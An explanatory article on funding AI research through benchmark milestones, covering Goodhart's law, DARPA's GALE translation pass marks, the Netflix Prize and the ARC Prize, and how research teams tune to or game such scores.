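# Paying for AI research by benchmark score: funding milestones and how they are gamed

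## How a test score comes to release money, and what Goodhart's law predicts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A simple one consists of a few hundred exam questions with an answer key, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. In other benchmarks, the system repairs a computer program, translates a text, or makes a prediction that someone later checks against measurements. Researchers report scores in papers, and companies report them when they release products. Some funders also make money depend on the scores. A government agency may renew research contracts only for the teams with the best results, and a prize may go to the first team above a certain score.

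A milestone here is a result, written into a grant, contract or prize, that releases money or other support when a team reaches it. The score a team needs is the pass mark. Scores appeal to funders because both sides can check them, whereas progress reports come from the people who want the next payment. But a score is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the funder wants, such as translations that a defence agency's analysts can rely on. Once the proxy earns money, a team has a reason to raise it in whatever way takes the least effort.

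### How the payment works

Research agencies in the United States often use contracts with options. The agency pays for a first phase of a year or two and has the right, but not the duty, to buy further phases. It uses a go/no-go test between phases to decide whether to keep funding a team. A team that fails keeps the money it has already earned but gets no funding for later phases.

A contract can also set a fixed payment for each milestone, such as a working prototype or a score of 80 percent. The team then bears the risk of its own costs, since the payment is the same whether the work took a month or a year. In a knock-out competition, the funder starts with many teams, drops some after each stage and gives larger sums to those that remain, so a team may meet every requirement and still lose to a better one. In a prize competition, entrants spend their own money, and the sponsor pays only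 if somebody succeeds. Private investors may promise a total and release it in instalments, called tranches, each conditional on something such as a technical result, a date or a business event.

These forms differ greatly in how much depends on a single number. If a contract pays a million dollars for a score of 80 percent and nothing for 79, a team at 79 has a strong incentive to gain the last point any way it can. A funder who treats the score as one consideration among several reduces that pressure, but leaves the team less sure of what it must do to keep its money.

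### Which funders use scores now

Among current programmes, DARPA's *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026) links scores to continued funding most closely. This call for proposals comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military. DARPA wants AI to cut the flight testing of new aircraft tenfold. Each team must build a "digital twin", a fast computer model of the aircraft that corrects itself from flight data, and an AI test agent that picks the safe manoeuvres from which the model will learn most. For twelve months the teams compete in rounds, in which government testers compare their systems' predictions with detailed simulations and with flight data the teams have not seen. The teams with the top results across the programme's metrics go on to an optional eighteen-month second phase.

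For most of its metrics, DARPA sets a threshold and a more ambitious objective, and tightens both in the second phase. The threshold for missed safety alarms, for instance, goes from a rate below 0.1 to one below 0.01. Several other metrics have no pass mark and DARPA ranks the teams instead, so a team could clear every threshold and still lose its place. At the end of the second phase, which uses a real aircraft, DARPA will compare the number of test points (the separate flight conditions at which engineers take measurements) in the AI's plan with the number in the conventional plan that pilots flew earlier on the same aircraft. Unlike most benchmarks, this comparison measures almost exactly what DARPA wants to buy. Payments within each phase follow a separate schedule of milestones, which can tie money to a report or a delivery as easily as to a score.

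The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which does for the US intelligence services roughly what DARPA does for the military, has tied funding less closely to scores. Its HIATUS programme, which IARPA planned to run for 42 months from October 2022, set teams to write software that recognises the author of a text and software that disguises the author. Each phase had three evaluations. The teams handed over their software, and independent testers ran it on a sealed test, whose contents the teams never saw. One measure was how often another text by the same author appeared among the top eight search results. The disguising software had to defeat rival teams' recognition software, so a team's result depended partly on how good its opponents were. Targets rose with each phase, while the texts shrank from more than 700 words to 20 or 30.

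The later phases were options, and IARPA had sole discretion over whether to fund them. The decision depended on performance, programme goals, available funds and IARPA's own priorities, so a high score strengthened a team's case for more money but did not entitle the team to it. IARPA also reserved the right to revise the metrics and the testing method during the programme.

Some targets have no stated payment attached. *Video Linking and Intelligence from Non-Collaborative Sensors (Video LINCS)* (Meth, 2024) presents IARPA's draft plan for software that finds the same person or vehicle in recordings from unconnected cameras. For matching people over short intervals, the plan sets target F1 scores of 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9 in three successive phases. The F1 score is twice the number of correct matches, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false matches and the misses. With 90 correct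 matches, 10 false ones and 10 misses, it is 180/200, or 0.9. The plan also specifies a sealed test for these targets but does not make a team's funding depend on the result.

European funders rely more on people's judgement. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI* is a knock-out competition run by the German Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation that aims to found AI laboratories able to compete with American and Chinese ones. Up to ten teams receive up to €3 million each, up to six of them then receive up to €8 million each, and up to three finalists receive up to €15.5 million each, all within 24 months. The maximum awards total €124.5 million, close to the €125 million that SPRIND (2026) gave as the size of the competition when it named the ten teams in July. A jury of researchers, founders and investors reviews the results after each stage, and no benchmark decides who advances. Next Frontier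 AI's *Meet the jury* describes the jury's members as able to tell a real breakthrough from "a well-dressed incremental idea". A jury suits this competition because SPRIND excludes mere refinements of existing designs, and an early version of something new might well do badly on benchmarks developed around those designs. However, a losing team cannot check a jury's verdict as it could check a score.

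The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees of safety. One call for proposals under ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £14.2 million to three to six teams for software and user interfaces, with a go/no-go decision after twelve months. ARIA makes that decision without a benchmark, by judging whether the software teams have worked out full requirements for the system they will build and whether the interface teams have designed and tested a small set of interfaces. Afterwards the interface teams depend on reviews from the other researchers who use their work.

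In a second call that year under *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA offered a single grant of £18 million for machine-learning research. It asked applicants to propose their own metrics, measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools, and predict how each metric would move over two years, allowing for the general progress of AI as well as their own work. (ARIA has since turned this part of the programme towards applications.) Allowing for general progress matters whenever funders pay by score. When every developer's models improve within months, a team may reach a target set last year just by swapping in a newer model, and the funder then pays for progress that somebody else made.

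The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, also gives research grants through its Alignment Project, where experts again choose among written proposals. AI safety grants rarely depend on scores, and IARPA's programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models is one of the few exceptions. Funders usually pick people and a plan, pay on the basis of costs and reports, and let the researchers change direction when an idea fails. They probably avoid scores partly because much safety research has no agreed measure of success. Nobody knows, for example, what pass mark to set for a better theory of why a model deceives its users.

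### The case for paying on scores

The best historical argument for tying research funding to tests comes from speech and language technology. The linguist Mark Liberman told the story in his 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Fred Jelinek, as did the computational linguist Kenneth Church in *A Tribute to Charles Wayne* (2018). In the 1960s John Pierce of Bell Labs chaired a committee that wrote a damning report on machine translation. In 1969 he wrote a letter accusing speech recognition researchers of living on glamour and deceit, and complained that nobody could tell from their demonstrations whether the field was making progress. American funding for both fields dwindled for years.

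In the mid-1980s Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restored the funding with a design that answered Pierce's objections. Under this "common task" method, every team worked on the same task with the same training data. A neutral body, the US standards agency now known as NIST, scored all the systems on test data the teams had not seen, and the teams then met to explain their work to each other. Error rates fell year after year, though some researchers disliked the method and compared it to being back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over.

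Liberman gives several reasons why it worked. Funders could defend the spending because they could see whether there was progress. Researchers with an automatic score could try a change and know by the next morning whether it helped, instead of waiting for a yearly review. And because everyone used the same data, when a good idea raised one laboratory's score, the others could understand the improvement and copy it. Only the first reason has much to do with money. The other two would apply to a shared test with no payment attached, so the common task tradition supports shared measurement more strongly than it supports paying for a particular score. DARPA did later tie payment to particular scores, with yearly pass marks for machine translation.

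*Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, a recent proposal for the United States by Krier and Wang, rests on much the same history. They observe that AI companies steer their research by benchmarks. Existing benchmarks come mostly from firms with a product to improve and academics with a paper to publish, which leaves gaps where the public interest is large and the commercial return is uncertain. Their main example is clinical trials. Nearly 90 percent of promising drugs fail, and a model that could predict late-stage results from early data would save a great deal, but no single company has reason to assemble the national dataset it would need. Krier and Wang would have a government office commission outside experts to build the dataset and the test, then host a public leaderboard ranking systems by score. Their $50 million budget allots $5 million to each of five benchmarks and $25 million to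 running the office.

They do not propose paying developers by score. They think visibility and prestige are enough of a reward because, in their view, whenever a benchmark becomes widely used, the ability it measures improves. They cite FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems on which no model scored above 2 percent at its launch in 2024 and the best reached 25 percent within months. By September 2026 models had reached 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The pattern is real, but scores would rise whether models got better at mathematics or only at one set of problems. Telling the two apart takes a second test that developers have not been aiming at.

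It also matters who chooses the test. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the 231 benchmarks that eleven leading developers highlighted when they released models in 2025. Of these, 63.2 percent were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in just one release. The common task method relied on one test for everybody and an outside scorer. A funder who lets a developer choose the benchmark for a milestone has neither, and may be paying for a score that no competitor has tried to beat.

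### What happens to a measure that earns money

The standard objection to paying by test score is Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. He was referring to the relation between the amount of money in the economy, interest rates and incomes, which had looked stable in past data but broke down in the early 1970s, when the authorities wanted to use it to set policy. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim about social statistics. He wrote that the more heavily officials rely on a figure for their decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. By his account, when officials judge schools by test results,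 the results stop being informative and the teaching gets worse.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than Goodhart's or Campbell's. They described tendencies that grow with the pressure on a measure, so a target can still work for a while, or permanently, if the pressure is low or the measure is hard to corrupt.

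Baack and colleagues describe a milder form of the problem in AI benchmarks, in which developers tune their models with knowledge of how a test works, and a more severe form, in which they train on the test's own contents. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can also happen by accident, since most popular benchmarks are static, meaning their questions are public and never change.

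David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separated four ways in which a proxy and a goal come apart.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example with a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, and choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest. | The winner of a short test does worse on a fresh set of questions. |
| Extremal | The link between score and goal holds in the ordinary range and fails at the extremes. | Three percent of the answer key is wrong, so a system can get from 97 to 100 percent only by matching the errors. |
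| Causal | Score and goal rose together because of some third thing, and raising the score alone leaves the goal where it was. | Larger models did better both at exam questions and at office work; drilling a model on exam questions improves only the first. |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own know the measure and work on it. | A team that needs the payment trains its model on leaked answers. |

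These variants call for different judgements about the people involved. The regressional variant can appear without anyone doing anything wrong. The extremal and causal variants can come from honest tuning, including overfitting, which means adjusting a system so closely to particular test or training data that it does worse on new data. Gaming means raising the score in ways that do not raise what the funder wanted to measure, and cheating is gaming that breaks a rule. A funder who sees only the final score cannot tell which of these happened.

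The regressional variant is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose that

score = ability + noise,

where the noise is pure chance and has nothing to do with ability. Scores then vary between teams for two reasons, and the variances, the usual statistical measure of spread, add up. If both quantities follow the familiar bell curve, the best guess about a team's ability is

expected ability above average = r × (score above average),

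with r equal to the variance of ability divided by the variance of the whole score. When half of the variance is noise, r is one half. A team that scores 10 points above average is then, on the best estimate, only 5 points better than average, and on a second test of the same kind it should expect to lose the other 5.

Noise on that scale is plausible. On a test of 50 questions where the average team's system has an even chance on each one, the luck of which questions come up gives the percentage score a variance of about 50, or a typical error of 7 points. If the teams' true abilities are spread just as widely, half of the variance in their scores is noise. If the pass mark is 60 percent, a team of exactly average ability, whose true level is 50, has about a 10 percent chance of getting the 30 or more correct answers it needs. With ten tries, each on fresh questions, its chance of passing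 at least once is about 66 percent. The chance is the same that at least one of ten average teams passes if each tries once, so a funder with ten such teams would pay for an advance that didn't happen about two times out of three, even if no one cheated.

Adding questions to the test remedies this. With 500 questions, the variance of the noise falls from 50 to 5, r rises to about 0.91, and a team that scores 10 points above average is probably 9 points better than average. An average team would have practically no chance of reaching 60 percent by luck, even with ten tries. A longer test does not help with the other three variants, because their error comes from how the teams raised the score. If the answers have leaked, a test ten times as long just measures more precisely what the model has memorised.

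## DARPA's yearly pass marks for machine translation

DARPA had set a written score target for language technology as early as 1971, when a group of scientists proposed a five-year speech programme and listed what a system should be able to do by 1976. The list, reproduced in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, required a system to understand connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and to get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The system could rely on a narrow task and "a highly artificial syntax". Harpy, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in September 1976, had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood 5 percent of the test sentences. Its designers had compiled every sentence the grammar allowed into one network, and the program looked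 for the path through it that best matched the sounds. On average, only 33 words could come next at any point in a sentence. Two rival systems with looser grammars, which allowed an average of 105 and 196 next words, misunderstood 76 and 56 percent of their sentences respectively.

The specification allowed Harpy's restricted grammar, which does not fully explain the result anyway. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, misunderstood 9 percent of sentences on the same task, and Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's lead partly to more thorough debugging and tuning. Still, one participating team had described its goal as "a natural conversation about a specific problem domain" (Walker, 1976, *Speech Understanding Through Syntactic and Semantic Analysis*), and a program that could only recognise sentences from a fixed grammar fell well short of that. Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach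 to Speech Understanding*, called the effort one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget. This success brought no more money. The programme ended on schedule in 1976, and active development of Hearsay-II stopped with it. *Language Research at DARPA* (Olive, 2006) dates the start of the agency's next spoken language programme to 1983.

GALE (Global Autonomous Language Exploitation) began in 2005 with a much broader aim. DARPA wanted software that could translate Arabic and Chinese broadcasts and web pages into English and pick out the facts an analyst had asked for. It received 21 proposals and chose three teams, led by IBM, the nonprofit research institute SRI International and the research contractor BBN Technologies. Defense Industry Daily's *Firms Continue GALE Work on Automated Translation (updated)* lists first contracts of $12.9 million for IBM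 and $9.5 million for BBN. After each yearly go/no-go test, DARPA could drop the weakest team or close the programme, as Bergstein (2006) reported for the Associated Press.

DARPA put the accuracy of the best existing systems at 55 percent for text and 35 percent for speech. The first-year pass marks were 75 percent for text and 65 percent for speech, and the fifth-year goal was 95 percent for both.

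### How GALE scored a translation

The usual measure of machine translation at the time was BLEU, an automatic score based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations of the same text. Olive, who managed GALE, thought BLEU was a great tool for research but complained that it was not sensitive to accuracy or comprehensibility. For example, a translation that leaves out the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence while still sharing nearly all its phrases with the human version.

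DARPA therefore had people do the scoring, under a method that the standards agency NIST worked out and that Przybocki, Sanders and Le (2006), in *Edit Distance*, describe. Translators first agree on one careful reference translation. An editor, who needs excellent English but no Arabic or Chinese, then compares the machine's translation with the reference. The editor makes the fewest changes that give the machine's version the same meaning in understandable English. Finally, software counts the changes:

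error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + moves) / words in the reference

accuracy = 1 − error rate

Each inserted, deleted or replaced word counts as one edit. Moving a phrase also counts as one edit, whatever its length and however far it moves.

In one of NIST's examples, the machine's sentence opened correctly with some words about ending a military conflict, but continued "on October 6 on a a comprehensive blockade against Palestine". After editing, it read "the Israeli military began a comprehensive blockade against Palestine on October 6". The edits were:

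| Change | Edits |
|---|---|
| Insert a comma and the words "the Israeli military" | 4 |
| Replace the second "on" with "began" | 1 |
| Delete the repeated "a" | 1 |
| Move "on October 6" to the end | 1 |
| Total | 7 |

The reference had 20 words, so the error rate was 7/20, or 35 percent, and the accuracy was 65 percent. That met the first-year pass mark for speech, yet a reader could not have learned from the unedited sentence who was behind the blockade. In one of Olive's examples, with 67 percent accuracy, the Iraqi town of Baquba was translated as "the city of penalty". Every edit has the same weight, so losing a town's name lowers a team's score no more than adding an unneeded "the".

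The method tracked meaning better than the automatic scores. In a NIST trial on Chinese news, its average correlation with careful human judgements of meaning was 0.83, against 0.76 for BLEU, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Its weakness was that scores varied with the editor. When five volunteers corrected the same Arabic translations, the error rate ranged from 25.1 to 27.9 percent for the best system and from 41.4 to 50.7 percent for the worst.

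In the official tests, several people edited each text, and the score used the lowest edit count for each sentence. This fits the definition of the error rate, which is based on the fewest edits needed, but it lowers the result considerably. Roukos (2006), in *Rosetta*, reported that IBM's error rate on Arabic news was 21.2 percent after the first round of editing and 16.5 percent at the end of the procedure. IBM also had its own editors correct a sample of 18 Arabic news documents from all three teams, and they found error rates of 33 to 34 percent, where the official editors had found 19 to 21. The same translations were therefore about 80 percent accurate according to the official editors and about 67 percent accurate according to IBM's, with the pass mark of 75 percent in between. Comparisons between the teams were more reliable, because the same official editors scored every team.

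### The first-year test

In June 2006 the teams received the test, which consisted of hours of audio and dozens of documents. BBN's team passed in both languages:

| | Pass mark | BBN, Arabic | BBN, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Speech | 65% | 69.4% | 67.1% |

IBM did better than BBN on Arabic text, and SRI did better in Mandarin. BBN passed on text by 0.3 and 0.2 points, far less than the differences between NIST's volunteer editors, so slightly stricter editors could have failed the same translations.

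The test ran on an honour system. Each team kept the material at its own site, ran its own software and sent in the translations later. An engineer could have read the documents and adjusted the system to them, or corrected a translation by hand. Bergstein reported no sign that anyone did, and thought the arrangement suited an open field in which everyone knew what the others were trying. NIST took more precautions for BOLT, a later DARPA translation programme. Under NIST's *BOLT Activity A Machine Translation Evaluation Plan for Phase 2* (2013), the test texts stayed secret through all phases, and teams had to hand over copies of their systems afterwards so that NIST could check that they ran. Secrecy mattered more in BOLT because NIST used some of the same texts two years running.

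Even on trust, a fresh test revealed weaknesses that the teams' own measurements had missed. Between December 2005 and June 2006, IBM cut its speech recognition system's word errors by 42 percent in both languages, measured on an older set of recordings. The system got 13.7 percent of the words in Arabic news broadcasts wrong on the practice recordings for GALE, but 24.4 percent on the official test. Roukos traced much of the gap to a Lebanese broadcaster from which IBM had very little training data. The gap arose without any gaming, because IBM had improved its system on the kinds of speech it had and the test included others.

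DARPA took three months to announce who had passed, and by then all three teams had started on the second year's work. It cut none of them, because its director, Anthony Tether, and Olive decided that each had made enough progress to continue. The results had largely met the targets, but Tether and Olive used their own judgement rather than applying the scores automatically.

### From averages to documents

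For the second year, DARPA raised the pass marks and no longer accepted a high average alone. A team now had to reach a high accuracy on most of the documents. Two invented systems, each translating ten documents of equal length, illustrate the reason.

| System | Accuracy by document | Average | Documents at 80% or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | seven at 90%, three at 40% | 75% | 7 of 10 |
| B | eight at 81%, two at 50% | 74.8% | 8 of 10 |

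System A passes a test that requires an average of 75 percent, although three of its ten translations are close to useless. An analyst who cannot read Arabic cannot easily tell which three, so has to doubt the other seven too. System B just misses that average, but it passes a test that requires 80 percent accuracy on 80 percent of the documents, and an analyst can rely on it more often.

DARPA set that target for spoken Mandarin in the third phase, and asked for 85 percent accuracy on 85 percent of spoken Arabic material, according to Speech Technology's *GALE Winds Blow at BBN*. Robinson's *Soldiers Search Syntax* reported that DARPA wanted the required accuracy in 90 to 95 percent of documents by the end of the programme.

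The new rule also has a gap, because System B would still pass if its two worst translations dropped from 50 percent to zero. A team that cares only about passing has reason to work on the documents just below the line and give up on the hopeless ones, which may be those with the most slang or the worst audio.

IBM's engineers were soon planning around individual documents. They tried to use automatic scores to predict the error rate human editors would find in each document, and their predictions for news text were typically off by 5 to 6 points. Roukos estimated that to be 95 percent confident of passing, a team would need about 100 practice documents near the pass mark, and therefore about 1,000 for each type of material. Planning this way was legitimate, and the demand for more practice data was useful in itself. BBN listed what had caused most of the errors in the documents that missed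 the third-phase targets.

### Missed targets in the third phase

The third phase tested four kinds of material in each language: newswire, web text, broadcast news and broadcast conversation. According to *AGILE*, BBN's final report on the phase (Makhoul, 2010), the team passed all four tests in Arabic. In Chinese it passed only on web text and came close on the other three. By BBN's account these were the best results of any team in both languages, so enforcing the targets strictly would probably have ended all work on Chinese.

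BBN concluded that Chinese was much harder to translate into English than Arabic. It also tested human translators, who were less accurate from Chinese than from Arabic. DARPA had set a lower target for spoken Mandarin than for spoken Arabic, but it was evidently still too high. Pass marks for research often have this problem, because the funder has to choose the number before anyone knows how hard the task is. A team that misses the target may have done poor work, or the task may have been harder than the funder expected.

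DARPA responded to the trouble with Chinese by spending more. In 2008, before the third-phase test, it gave BBN an extra $5 million to help it reach the Mandarin targets. Makhoul also mentions a Chinese "retest" that BBN labelled phase 2.5, so the teams seem to have had a second try between the second and third phases. A second try is reasonable if a team has improved its system in the meantime, but it also gives the team another chance to pass by luck. BBN then planned a special effort on Chinese for the fourth phase. UPI reported that DARPA awarded BBN another $14 million in July 2009 for its Arabic work.

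Scores did not determine what DARPA funded next in either the translation programme or the speech programme of the 1970s. DARPA continued its translation funding after BBN missed three of its eight targets, but it had stopped funding the speech programme after Harpy's makers beat their target.

### Tuning to automatic stand-ins

Human editing was far too slow for daily work. The first-year test had about 10,000 words of each of four kinds of material in each language. NIST's volunteers mostly edited 750 to 830 words an hour, so one pass over one team's translations would have taken an editor about 100 hours. Between tests, the GALE teams therefore aimed mostly at two automatic scores, BLEU and TER (translation edit rate). TER counts edits by the same rules as the human method but measures the distance to an existing reference translation. A correct translation that uses different words gets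 a bad TER score, whereas a human editor would leave it alone.

Makhoul describes how the choice between two versions of BLEU affected BBN's translations. The versions, one from NIST and one from IBM, differed slightly in how they penalised translations for being too short. Systems that BBN tuned with NIST's version produced shorter output than those tuned with IBM's. BBN already knew that its translations tended to drop important words, and it suspected that the choice of score was making this worse, so it paid for a round of human editing to compare the two. Tuning with IBM's version gave slightly better translations, and a member of the team reports that BBN's group switched to it. The small difference in the formula had made BBN's translations lose some meaning, which BBN could discover only by checking them against the slower human measure.

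The same report contains a clear case of overfitting. BBN tried giving each sentence in its training data a separate weight, chosen to minimise TER on a set of practice texts. This significantly improved accuracy on those texts, but on other texts it did no better than a simpler method that gave a single weight to each collection of sentences. IBM, however, was developing a translation model without training it directly to improve BLEU or TER.

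This tuning was honest, and DARPA's choice of measure limited the harm. DARPA based its go/no-go decision on human editing, so BBN had nothing to gain from a higher BLEU score if the translations lost meaning, and it had good reason to look for cases where the two measures disagreed. If DARPA had set its pass marks in BLEU, the version that favoured shorter output could have earned BBN a better result for worse translations. Human editing was expensive, but DARPA needed it only once a year.

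### Did the threat of being cut matter?

By its own measures, GALE made fast progress, at least in Arabic. DARPA put the accuracy of speech translation at 35 percent before the programme. If the third-phase target was the one Speech Technology reported, BBN's pass means that about three years later its system reached 85 percent accuracy on at least 85 percent of Arabic broadcasts. The gain was certainly large, but its exact size is unclear because the two figures come from different tests.

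The evidence that the higher scores made the software more useful is weaker. Robinson wrote that the military had a dozen GALE systems in use around the world. As an example of their value, he reported that US Central Command received about 5,000 Arabic articles a week and used GALE to select the 300 or so worth sending to human translators. However, Olive gives the same two numbers for May 2005, six months before the first GALE contracts. Central Command was then using earlier software, and DARPA put the accuracy of text translation at 55 percent. A poor translation was good enough because analysts only needed to see roughly what an article was about. GALE's pass marks therefore cannot have produced this saving in translators' time, though better translations may well have helped with other tasks.

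In the first year, the teams felt pressure from the threat of losing the contract. The Spokesman-Review's *Nothing is getting lost in translation*, another version of the Associated Press story, quotes John Makhoul, head of BBN's team, calling ejection "unthinkable" a few months before the test. One of his colleagues boasted that many team members would answer an e-mail at three in the morning. After DARPA spared everyone, Makhoul said the pressure was higher than before because the second-year goals were harder.

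A threat should lose force each time a funder fails to carry it out, and after the third phase the teams had good reason to think that DARPA would forgive a near miss. They could not be sure, because DARPA did drop contractors in other programmes. In November 2006, in the same weeks that newspapers were reporting GALE's reprieve, it cut a supercomputer programme from three vendors to two, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010). Leniency may also have made cheating on an honour-system test less tempting, since a team that expects a discussion and perhaps a retest at 74.9 percent has much less reason to cheat than one that expects to lose its funding.

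No one can say how much of the progress came from the threat, because all three teams also got large budgets, new training data, a yearly deadline and two strong rivals, and no fourth team worked under the same conditions without the pass marks. The pass marks clearly helped to direct effort, since DARPA's extra money and BBN's plans for the fourth phase both focused on the areas with the weakest scores. But a yearly test with published targets could have done that without any threat. Error rates had also fallen steadily under the common task method of the 1980s.

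## Prizes with a fixed pass mark: the Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

DARPA's managers could forgive a near miss in GALE because they had kept the decision for themselves. A sponsor who announces a prize for a particular score gives up much of that freedom. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, promised one million dollars to whoever could predict its customers' film ratings 10 percent more accurately than its own software, Cinematch. It published more than 100 million one-to-five-star ratings that about 480,000 customers had given to 17,770 films. Entrants had to predict another 2.8 million ratings, which Netflix kept secret.

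Netflix measured accuracy by the root mean squared error:

error = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

Because of the squaring, a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error. Cinematch's error on the data that decided the prize was 0.9525, so the pass mark was 0.8572, slightly less than a tenth of a star lower.

Nobody knew whether cutting the error by 10 percent was possible. Netflix also offered a yearly progress prize of $50,000 to the leading team, provided the team had cut the error by at least 1 percent since the previous prize and published a description of its method. Rivals could then build on the leader's work instead of repeating it.

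### The leaderboard half and the deciding half

Netflix randomly split the secret ratings into two halves. Entrants submitted predictions for all 2.8 million ratings, at most once a day, without knowing which half each rating was in. The public leaderboard showed their error on one half. Netflix used the other half to decide the prize and kept those scores secret during the contest.

A team that submits a hundred versions of its system and keeps the one with the best leaderboard score is partly choosing the luckiest, and that luck does not carry over to the other half of the ratings, which decides the prize. Tuning to the leaderboard can raise a team's rank but won't win it the money, so the team does better to work on improvements that hold for all ratings.

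The end of the contest tested this design well. In June 2009 BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three leading teams, passed 10 percent on the leaderboard, which gave everyone else thirty days to beat it. Many of the remaining competitors merged into a team called The Ensemble and overtook it just before the deadline, by 10.10 percent to 10.09. On the deciding half, both had an error of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent. Netflix gave the million dollars to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted its predictions about twenty minutes earlier. After almost three years of submissions, scores on the two halves differed by only a few hundredths of a percentage point, so the teams had hardly overfitted. The size of the test also helped, because luck has little effect on a score based on 1.4 million ratings.

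### A winning blend that Netflix did not use

All the leading teams blended many models. The simplest kind of blend is a weighted sum:

prediction = w₁ × (prediction of model 1) + w₂ × (prediction of model 2) + …

To blend models, a team chooses the weights that give the smallest error on ratings it has set aside. Blending helps when the models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Even a poor model can help if its errors are unusual enough. Bell, Koren and Volinsky of AT&T Labs, who won the first progress prize in 2007, blended 107 sets of predictions. The final winners combined several hundred and used decision trees and neural networks to vary the weights from case to case.

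*Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars* (2012), by Netflix engineers Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explains what the company did with these results. The best single model in the 2007 blend used matrix factorisation, which gives each customer and film a short list of numbers, learned from the ratings, and predicts a high rating when the two lists match. That model's error was 0.8914. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, reached 0.8990, and a plain blend of the two reached 0.88. The full blend of 107 models reached 0.8712, against Cinematch's 0.9514 on the same leaderboard data, so blending two models achieved about nine tenths of the improvement.

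Netflix started using those two after rebuilding them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million and to take in new ratings as they arrived. It also tested some methods from the final winning blend, but judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then its customers were moving from DVDs to streaming. With streaming, Netflix could see what people played and whether they finished it, so predicting their star ratings mattered less.

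Reducing the error by a tenth of a star can improve recommendations. In *Factorization Meets the Neighborhood* (2008), Koren mixed each film that a customer had given five stars with a thousand random others, and found that models with slightly lower error ranked the favourites noticeably higher. But the pass mark ignored running costs, which mattered to Netflix. Adding a model to the blend took a team some work, but Netflix would pay to run it only if it used the result. No one gamed the test, because the winners' predictions were 10 percent better on fresh data.

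### The ARC puzzles

The ARC Prize is based on a set of puzzles that François Chollet, an AI researcher, published in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems it has not prepared for, which he regards as the core of general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One puzzle requires cropping the picture to a framed area, resizing the coloured objects and fitting them into holes of the same shape. The solver gets two attempts and must get every cell right in one of them.

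Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which in 2024 offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85 percent of the hidden puzzles. Under the rules described in *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), each entry had twelve hours on a single graphics processor, with no internet access, to solve the 100 hidden puzzles, and a team had to publish its code to receive any prize.

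| Contest | Version of the test | Best score by a prize-winner | Grand prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | none offered |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | $600,000 for 85%, unclaimed |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | $700,000 for 85%, unclaimed |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | awarded |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | $700,000 for 100%, unclaimed |

The top scorer in the 2024 ARC Prize, a team called MindsAI, reached 55.5 percent but won nothing because it chose to keep its method secret. ARC Prize's current rules require teams to release their code before they learn their official private scores. Teams therefore can't wait to see whether they have won before deciding whether to share, and those that lose have given away their methods for free.

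### Limits on computing

In 2024, the ARC Prize limited each entry to about $10 of computing, or ten cents a puzzle. The limit matters because many methods for these puzzles search through possible programs until one fits the examples, and they solve more puzzles the longer they search. Chollet and colleagues estimated that one such method would reach 85 percent if it tried about 100 million programs per puzzle, at a total cost of several million dollars. Without a limit, the prize could have gone to whoever spent the most on a known method.

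*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that in December 2024, just after the contest closed, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 percent at an estimated cost of $200 a puzzle and 88 percent at an estimated $20,000 a puzzle. The second score was above the pass mark, but it took about 200,000 times as much computing as a contest entry could use. OpenAI had not published the model, and the organisers had tested it on a "semi-private" set of puzzles. They use that set for commercial models because the questions pass through a company's servers and could leak. Commercial models cannot compete for the prize because entries run offline.

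More computing did not always help so much. In 2024 the organisers also ran a leaderboard that allowed $10,000 of computing per entry, a thousand times the contest's limit. Its top score was 53.6 percent, almost the same as the contest winner's.

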